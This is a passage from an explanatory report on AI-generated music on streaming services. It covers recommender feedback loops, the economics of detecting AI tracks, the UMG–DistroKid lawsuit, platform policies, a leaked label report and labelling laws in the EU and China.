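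Platforms can also adjust their rankings. In the simulation, Li and colleagues tried penalising items that gained popularity quickly or whose activity looked synchronised, and some of these penalties reduced the items' exposure. Penalising rapid gains in popularity would presumably also hold back a human musician whose song had just taken off.

### When the recommender shapes its own data

Fake plays are an extreme case of a common problem, since even genuine plays depend partly on what the recommender showed. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated this feedback loop before generative AI was common. In the simulation, popular items gained more and more exposure, variety fell, and the effect was generally stronger for users in the minority group, whose recommendations drifted further from their own tastes.

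In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) mathematically analyse newer recommenders that use the transformer, the design behind language models, to generate the next item from a user's history. They prove that such a system can give popular items more than a proportional share of exposure. For example, suppose two songs have 60% and 40% of plays, and exposure is proportional to the square of play share. The songs then get 69% and 31% of exposure. If plays match that exposure, the next round's split is 84% and 16%. They also find that when users follow the recommendations and the platform retrains on the resulting records, recommendations can become more concentrated over time, and the least popular items can disappear first.

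Han and colleagues call these records "synthetic", meaning that the recommender has shaped the behaviour they record, though the items could all be human-made. Most AI tracks get very few plays, so a loop that reduces the exposure of unpopular items would hide them, along with most music by little-known humans. The few AI tracks that became popular early would benefit.

How fast this happens depends on the recommender. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys over 15 rounds of retraining, with a language model playing each shopper. Two generative recommenders kept each shopper's range of products broader than two older ones did, and larger models were better at keeping niche products available. The generative recommenders still narrowed in the codes they use to represent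 items. These results are consistent with those of Han and colleagues, who show that concentration can occur in generative recommenders but don't claim that it is worse than in older ones.

### Generators that train on their own output

The term "feedback loop" is also often used for a different process, model collapse, in which a generative model trained on text or music from earlier models can produce less accurate and less varied output. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) treats model collapse as a separate field of study from the effects of recommenders.

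A recommender loop can change the share of listeners each song reaches without changing the catalogue, while a generator's loop changes the songs themselves. The two therefore need different remedies. Leaving AI songs out of a generator's training data does not fix a music service's recommender that has learned from bot plays, and fixing the recommender does not improve the next generator.

The feedback loops in search and AI training can connect. Xu and colleagues point out that if search engines rank AI images higher, people who collect images for training will pick up more of them, and both the next image generator and the next search engine will learn from them. User behaviour can also affect a generator's training data directly. Wang, Cai and colleagues, in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, give the example of a language model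 that serves one group of people badly. That group uses it less, so the developer collects less data from them, and the next version may serve them worse.

### Testing the loop on real people

Few experiments of any kind follow a recommender through repeated retraining. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies used fixed data and never updated the model. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber also screened 347 papers on reducing bias and found 24 that tested a method over several rounds, in a simulation or on live users. Only six or seven measured both fairness and accuracy. A correction that works in the first round can fail later, so one-round tests are weak evidence that a platform has solved the problem.

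Simulations can test a mechanism, but the reactions of their users are assumptions. Li and colleagues say that their agents are not calibrated to how people really click or listen. Yang and colleagues' shoppers are language models, which may react to AI-written descriptions differently from people. Zhou and colleagues did ask people. They took 50 cases from each product category, asked three colleagues which description would make them more inclined to buy, and found no consistent preference. This reasonably supports treating two product descriptions as equal, but it is little evidence of whether someone would keep listening to an AI singer, or would stop on learning that the singer did not exist.

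The simulations also leave out most of what platforms do. Deezer removes detected AI tracks from recommendations, which breaks the loop for those tracks even if the ranking model is biased. Spotify discounts the fake plays it detects, so only the ones it misses can train the model. Connecting CoSimRec to a real service would require knowing how many fake plays go undetected, and outsiders don't have that number.

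Studying real users over many rounds is hard because, as Yang and colleagues note, each algorithm keeps changing the environment that produces its users' next responses. The usual method, an A/B test that gives two random groups different recommenders, can also fail to detect the loop. If both groups' plays train the same model, a bias that one group's behaviour reinforces will spread to the other, and the difference between them will shrink. To avoid this, a platform would have to retrain each recommender only on its own group's plays and compare the share of AI items in their recommendations after every round.

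## What platforms gain and lose by detecting AI content

A music service that pays rights holders a fixed share of its revenue loses almost nothing directly when bots or AI tracks divert royalties. Suppose a service has 10 million subscribers who each pay €10 a month. It takes in €1.2 billion a year, pays out 70% and keeps €360 million. If AI tracks take 5% of the royalty pool, other rights holders lose €42 million and the service still keeps €360 million. If the service builds a detector to stop this, it pays for the detector and the other rights holders get the €42 million.

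Deezer, Tidal, Spotify, Apple and YouTube have all introduced measures against AI music since the start of 2025, even though by this reasoning no service would bother. Presumably they expect to lose something outside the royalty pool if they do nothing.

### What a service can lose

Lower storage costs are a small part of what platforms gain by detecting AI content. The streaming service Tidal expects to delete about 29 million AI tracks, according to Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*. At 50 megabytes each, the tracks would fill about 1,450 terabytes, which would cost about $350,000 a year to store at $20 per terabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage.

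Advertisers lose money when bots use free accounts, because they pay for advertisements that no person hears. This gives a platform that sells advertising a reason to catch fake plays, but not AI songs or videos that real people enjoy.

AI uploads also use up the trial plays that services set aside for new tracks. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that 43% of the tracks delivered to Tidal over 90 days were wholly AI-generated. If a service gave every new track the same number of trial plays, removing that 43% would let it give each remaining track about 1.75 times as many. But it could get the same benefit by giving AI tracks no trial plays, without telling listeners, so better recommendations are a reason to detect AI music but not to disclose it.

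The effect on subscribers matters more. In the example above, if AI music drove away 1% of subscribers, the service would lose €3.6 million a year and rights holders €8.4 million. A detector that cost €2 million a year would pay for itself if it stopped about one subscriber in 180 from leaving. However, people leave over AI music only if they notice it, and most participants in Deezer's listening test could not identify it. A label might therefore annoy some subscribers into leaving.

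The largest possible loss for a platform is a record company's licence. Universal Music Group, the biggest record company, has about 35% of the recorded-music market. If the imaginary service lost Universal's catalogue, and a fifth of its subscribers as a result, it would be €72 million a year worse off. Cutting the chance of that by three percentage points is worth about €2.2 million a year, more than the detector costs.

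YouTube's latest change fits this explanation. On 4 December 2026, Waleed Diab, its head of recorded music business, announced that YouTube was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from payouts from YouTube Music and Premium subscriptions. *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Diab told the Financial Times the financial effect on artists was not yet significant, and that music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to make the change and had pressed Spotify to do the same. Diab's announcement, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026), opens with praise from Universal's chief digital officer.

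YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025. If AI music had received 0.3% of that, the share the Chicago researchers estimated for Spotify, it would have earned about $24 million. Artists' losses on that scale explain the change less well than pressure from the labels does, although none of the reports mentions a threat to withdraw music.

### Reasons not to look

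A music service that doesn't check for AI avoids wrongly accusing musicians, who would have every reason to complain in public. The AI tracks it misses rarely draw complaints.

AI content can also earn platforms money. A subscription music service earns the same €10 from a subscriber whatever they play, so it gains little if they like AI songs. A video platform takes a share of advertising revenue, so it gains whenever an AI video keeps someone watching who would otherwise have left. This may help explain why YouTube excluded AI songs from subscription payments but still lets them earn advertising money. The exclusion doesn't reduce YouTube's own share, but removing advertisements from popular AI songs would.

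Another reason, Diab says in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026), is that YouTube's history as a site for people's own uploads makes it reluctant to ban whole categories that might find an audience.

The companies also have AI products to protect. Google owns the music generator Lyria, and Diab told Flynn that musicians who use it as an aid should still earn money and appear in recommendations. In May 2026 Spotify and Universal announced a paid tool that will let subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs whose artists agree to take part. Kołodziej (2026), in *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, objects that Spotify fights one kind of artificial music while selling another, and that the tool will favour songs that are already popular. His second objection is stronger. Unlike a flood of anonymous uploads, the tool has the artists' consent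 and pays them, but it gives listeners another reason to return to famous songs.

Platforms are also tempted by cheap music, as Spotify's background playlists suggested. Whether detection costs or earns a platform money depends on what happens to the royalties it withholds. Diab says YouTube's change keeps more of what subscribers pay "going to human artists". If a platform kept the money, it would profit from every track it classed as AI, including human tracks it misclassified.

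Counting AI tracks can also create evidence for a lawsuit. Universal and Sony are suing the generator Suno, and to defeat its fair use defence they need to show that AI songs harm the market for human ones. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reports that they asked a court to make the distributor DistroKid hand over monthly totals of the tracks its detector had analysed and flagged, and of the royalties those tracks had earned. DistroKid would not have had these totals if it had never run a detector.

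### Distributors and record labels

A distributor that charges for each release makes money from every AI track it accepts. One that takes a share of royalties makes money from every paid play, including fake ones that streaming services miss. DistroKid charges a flat fee for unlimited uploads and argues that it therefore has no reason to welcome bad actors (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*).

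This is true of extra uploads but not of extra customers. If 5% of DistroKid's roughly four million users had joined to release AI music and paid, say, $25 a year, they would bring in $5 million a year. The flat fee also means that a customer pays nothing extra to release a ten-thousandth track. If there were a charge of even $1 a track, each track would need about 250 plays to recover it, and Deezer says most AI tracks are never played.

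Universal sued DistroKid in a federal court in Delaware on 15 September 2026, calling the company an "AI-slop pipeline", according to Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*. Universal accuses DistroKid of distributing sped-up and slowed-down copies of Universal recordings, and of flooding services with AI slop while pretending to oppose it. Universal also claims that DistroKid tolerates such uploads because they inflate its catalogue and market value, Houghton (2026) reports in *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*.

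The point about market value is plausible. In July the private equity firm CVC agreed to buy a majority stake in DistroKid, in a deal Houghton values at $2 billion. If that were the value of the whole company, each user would be worth $500. The 200,000 AI uploaders in the example would then add $100 million to the price, 20 times what they pay in a year. A careful buyer would value them at less, since they could leave as soon as enforcement tightened.

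DistroKid delivers between 30% and 40% of all new music, but it delivered 75.8% of the AI tracks in a sample of 1,551 from the first quarter of 2026. Boles attributes the sample to a quarterly report by the Streaming Integrity Initiative. The tracks had been submitted for charts, so they may not represent ordinary uploads.

On 4 December DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. It says Universal identifies only five instances, out of tens of millions of recordings, in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that streaming services had not flagged. It also argues that Universal, which has 35% of the market, would gain more from inflated plays than a distributor would. That argument is wrong if the pool is fixed. If fake plays sent $100 million from the pool to AI tracks, Universal and its artists would lose about $35 million. If the fake plays were spread over all music in proportion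 to its popularity, Universal's share would stay the same. It would gain only if the fake plays favoured its songs.

The lawsuit also shows why a distributor may remove too much. Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, describes musicians whose songs vanished from streaming services in the following weeks. One, McGwire, lost six songs, including one accused of sampling a track released two years later. DistroKid said that only a "very small number" of recordings had been removed in response to Universal's claims. These were copyright disputes, so they are not evidence of how accurate AI detectors are, but a distributor would face a similar choice over a doubtful AI flag. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, while a customer may bring in only $25 a year.

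The record companies support AI music they are paid for and oppose AI music that takes a share of the royalty pool without paying them. Universal settled its case against the generator Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new service, and Warner did the same with Suno a month later. Universal says its suit against DistroKid "is not about" AI music that carries a clear label.

### Models of detection and disclosure

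Economists have begun to model when a platform should require creators to disclose AI use. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* compares a policy in which the platform relies only on its own imperfect detector with one in which creators must also declare AI use, though some may hide it. In the model, viewers value an AI item less once it is labeled, and they lose trust in creators caught hiding AI use. The platform decides how strictly to enforce the disclosure rule.

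Requiring disclosure is best for the platform only when AI content is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. One explanation is that a rule has little effect when AI content is too poor or expensive to be common, and when AI content is very good and cheap, labels reduce the value of something the platform profits from. As AI improves, the best policy moves from strict deterrence to partial checks and finally to no enforcement. Disclosure always makes content more transparent, but it lowers creators' combined gains and can discourage good AI work.

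In this model, engagement is a source of income, which fits video better than music. On a subscription music service, a good AI song mostly changes how money is divided among rights holders. The model also omits licences, which give a music service a reason to keep enforcing even when listeners no longer care.

An uploader's side of the decision is simpler. Declaring AI use pays when

income lost by declaring < chance of detection × penalty

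The more severely a platform treats declared AI music, the less it can rely on uploaders to declare it. Suppose an AI track would earn €12 a year and an AI label would cut its plays by a fifth. Declaring the track would cost the uploader €2.40. If the platform catches one in 20 undeclared tracks, the penalty has to exceed €48 to make declaring worthwhile. If the platform pays nothing for declared AI tracks, declaring costs the full €12 and the penalty has to exceed €240.

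Closing an account with a thousand such tracks would cost the uploader €12,000 a year. That would easily deter someone with a single account, but it would do less to deter someone who spreads tracks over many accounts, as Michael Smith did with invented artists.

### What the services have done

The table compares policies on fully AI-generated music. Earlier sections cover Deezer, which labels such tracks and stops recommending them, and Spotify, which excludes invented artists from recommendations.

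| Who | When | Treatment of a fully AI-generated track | How they identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandcamp | January 2026 | Not allowed, and neither is music made in substantial part by AI | Users' reports and its own review |
| Major record labels (a demand) | July 2026 | Kept out of the charts | Left to the chart companies |
| Apple Music | August 2026 | Labelled "Made With AI", as is any song with a material AI-generated part | Labels and distributors declare it |
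| Tidal, first policy | Until December 2026 | Labelled and unpaid, but still playable | Tidal's own detection |
| Tidal, new policy | From 9 December 2026 | Removed, with new deliveries rejected | Tidal's own detection |
| YouTube | December 2026 | No subscription royalties, but possible advertising revenue | Its own technology, declarations and digital watermarks |

Apple's label relies on suppliers to declare AI use, including those with the least reason to be candid. A record company with a reputation to protect will probably do so, but an uploader of 10,000 anonymous piano tracks gains nothing by it. Barmack notes that Apple had been collecting the same information from suppliers through internal tags since March. Boles (2026), in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, reports that Apple has also built its own detection tools, which could be used to check the declarations.

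Tidal's experience suggests that one service can achieve little by withholding payment. It was already refusing to pay royalties on AI tracks, yet on 6 November more than 60% of the tracks delivered to it were AI-generated, the highest share it had seen. This is probably because distributors send a track to many services at once. An uploader who hopes to earn money on Spotify loses nothing by including Tidal, and may not know that Tidal pays nothing.

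Boles estimates that Tidal will delete 29 million tracks, and Resnikoff (2026), in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*, estimates about 27 million. Deezer had detected 42 million AI tracks by August. Tidal may receive fewer of them than Deezer, or its detector may miss more. The ban should have little effect on listening because most of the flagged songs went unheard, according to GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026). The few people who sought out an AI song will lose it, though. Tidal says it has also taken down more than 65,000 tracks it suspected of impersonating artists, about one for every 450 tracks it now expects to delete.

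Under YouTube's rule, a track that is entirely AI-generated gets no subscription money, but one with a human vocal can get the full rate. An uploader could exploit this by recording one sung phrase and pasting it into thousands of songs. Boles points out that YouTube has not explained what counts as "fully" AI-generated or how an artist can contest a decision. A lower threshold for AI use would catch more of these tracks, but also tracks by many working musicians. In a survey by the distributor Ditto Music, which Boles cites, 47% of more than 5,000 independent artists said they used AI somewhere in their process.

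Tate (2026), in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*, reported on 29 July that the labels wanted AI songs kept out of charts around the world. This demand concerns publicity more than royalties. A chart position brings press coverage and new listeners, whose plays then train the recommenders. Excluding AI songs would also leave more places for the labels' own artists. The AI remixes that Universal plans to license would be the difficult cases, because they could be just as synthetic as the songs it wants excluded.

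### Why smaller services moved first

Deezer began scanning uploads for AI music in January 2025, Bandcamp banned it a year later, and Tidal will be the first major streaming service to remove it. YouTube and Spotify are far larger and have been more cautious. This seems odd, because a detector costs roughly the same to develop for 5 million subscribers as for 300 million, so it should be a better investment for a larger service.

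One explanation is that the big streaming services offer nearly the same songs at similar prices, so a small one needs to give people another reason to choose it. Tidal presents itself as the service that pays artists more, and Giella quotes its promise that their music won't be "buried under tracks no one asked for". Deezer can also sell its detector to others, while Tidal and Bandcamp don't appear to sell one.

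Smaller services also have fewer conflicts of interest. None of the three has a music generator like Google's Lyria. Bandcamp has no shared subscription pool. Fans buy albums and songs directly from artists, and Bandcamp takes a percentage of each sale, so an AI album that nobody buys takes no money from other artists. Bandcamp's reputation among musicians and record buyers therefore explains its ban better than royalty dilution does.

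Wrongly removing a song also does less harm on a small service. If a musician gets 1% of their streaming income from Tidal and 40% from Spotify, a wrong removal costs them 40 times as much on Spotify. The larger company has more reason to worry about lawsuits and bad publicity, and to make a song harder to find instead of deleting it.

Apple does not fit this pattern neatly. It is one of the largest services and has no ad-funded free tier, so it has less commercial reason than YouTube to keep AI songs. It still chose declared labels, the mildest measure in the table.

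### The leaked label report

On 7 December 2026 the Guardian published findings from a leaked report by one of the three major record companies, which it did not name. The report examined how Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube label AI music, and found unlabelled AI songs with millions of plays. The acts behind these songs included Sienna Rose, the soul singer whose songs reached a Spotify chart in January, and Enlly Blue, another AI act.

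Summaries of the leaked report differ on where labels were missing. Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, lists both acts as unlabelled on all five services. Houghton (2026), in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*, writes that the same release could be labelled on one service and not on another. They can both be right if every service failed to label some of the acts' releases, but not the same ones. The report rated Deezer the most consistent at labelling.

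The services gave the Guardian different answers:

- Spotify said it labels AI personas only if listeners might mistake them for people. Some acts that presented themselves as human were still unlabelled when the Guardian published. Spotify also said that it does not promote AI-generated music, which goes further than its published rules, since those allow it to recommend AI songs by real musicians.
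- Apple said it was asking the labels and distributors concerned to review the tracks and add AI tags. Anadolu Ajansı's *The Guardian* reports instead that Apple did not say whether it would label the music. The accounts are compatible if Apple left the decision to its suppliers.
- YouTube added labels to the tracks the Guardian had identified.
- Deezer said uploaders can get past its detector by using tools that strip out the traces of AI, and that a future update would probably catch these tracks.
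- Tidal did not reply.

Deezer's answer matches the experiments in which altered audio defeated its researchers' published detectors. It also means that popular AI songs can be among those detectors miss, because an act with millions of plays has more reason to pay for such a tool than an uploader with few plays. Measurements would then understate AI music's share of listening by more than the number of missed tracks suggests.

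The report is good evidence that labels are inconsistent, since anyone could check the same artist pages. It is much weaker evidence of how often services fail, because it comes from a company that competes with AI music, wants stricter rules, and would naturally pick well-known cases.

Critics blamed platforms for relying on uploaders to declare AI content honestly. Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, called the platforms' approach "very permissive". Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, who used to run the trade body UK Music, said the problem was not too hard to tackle, pointing to measures that Deezer, Tidal and YouTube had already taken. Tom Morrison, a Liberal Democrat MP, called for a national investigation. Platforms can do more, as Njoku-Goodwin argued, but a service that stops using these declarations has to rely on detectors and accept their mistakes.

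### Laws on labelling

Legal duties could change these calculations by making it costly to do nothing. The main laws bind different companies.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking rule | Companies that provide AI generators | Mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market |
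| EU AI Act, deepfake rule | People and businesses that use AI professionally | Disclose realistic imitations of real people, places or events | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, systemic risk rules | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce serious risks, including those from recommenders | August 2023 for the first platforms |
| China's labelling measures | AI generators, platforms, app stores and users in China | Add visible and hidden labels, and check for them | 1 September 2025 |

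The AI Act's marking rule applies to a company such as Suno if it offers its generator in the EU, but not to a streaming service that only hosts the songs. The rule could make detection easier for the service, which would only need to read a mark instead of searching for faint traces of a decoder. The mark has to be as robust as is technically feasible, but an uploader may still be able to remove it, and generators that people run on their own computers may never add one.

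The deepfake rule would cover a song that convincingly imitates a living singer, though for artistic works a disclosure that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment is enough. The rule would probably not cover an invented singer's voice, because the definition concerns content that resembles something or someone that exists. An AI band like The Velvet Sundown could therefore probably release its songs without a label, even if its operators were professionals in the EU.

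The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to examine whether the design of their recommender systems contributes to risks such as harm to children, public health or elections, and to reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The first group it designated in 2023 included YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and Amazon's store, but no dedicated music service. The listed risks don't include lost royalties. The law is therefore more relevant to AI videos that YouTube shows to toddlers, or to false war footage, than to an AI-generated piano track.

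China's measures come closest to requiring what the music industry wants, because they make platforms do some of the checking. A platform must look for a hidden label in each file's data and, if it finds one, tell the audience that the item is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares AI use, the platform must mark the item as possibly AI-generated. If it finds other traces of AI, it must mark the item as suspected AI-generated. The measures also prohibit people from maliciously removing labels, but they don't require platforms to run a detector as thorough as Deezer's. A song can therefore still reach listeners unmarked if someone has removed its hidden label and the uploader doesn't declare AI use.
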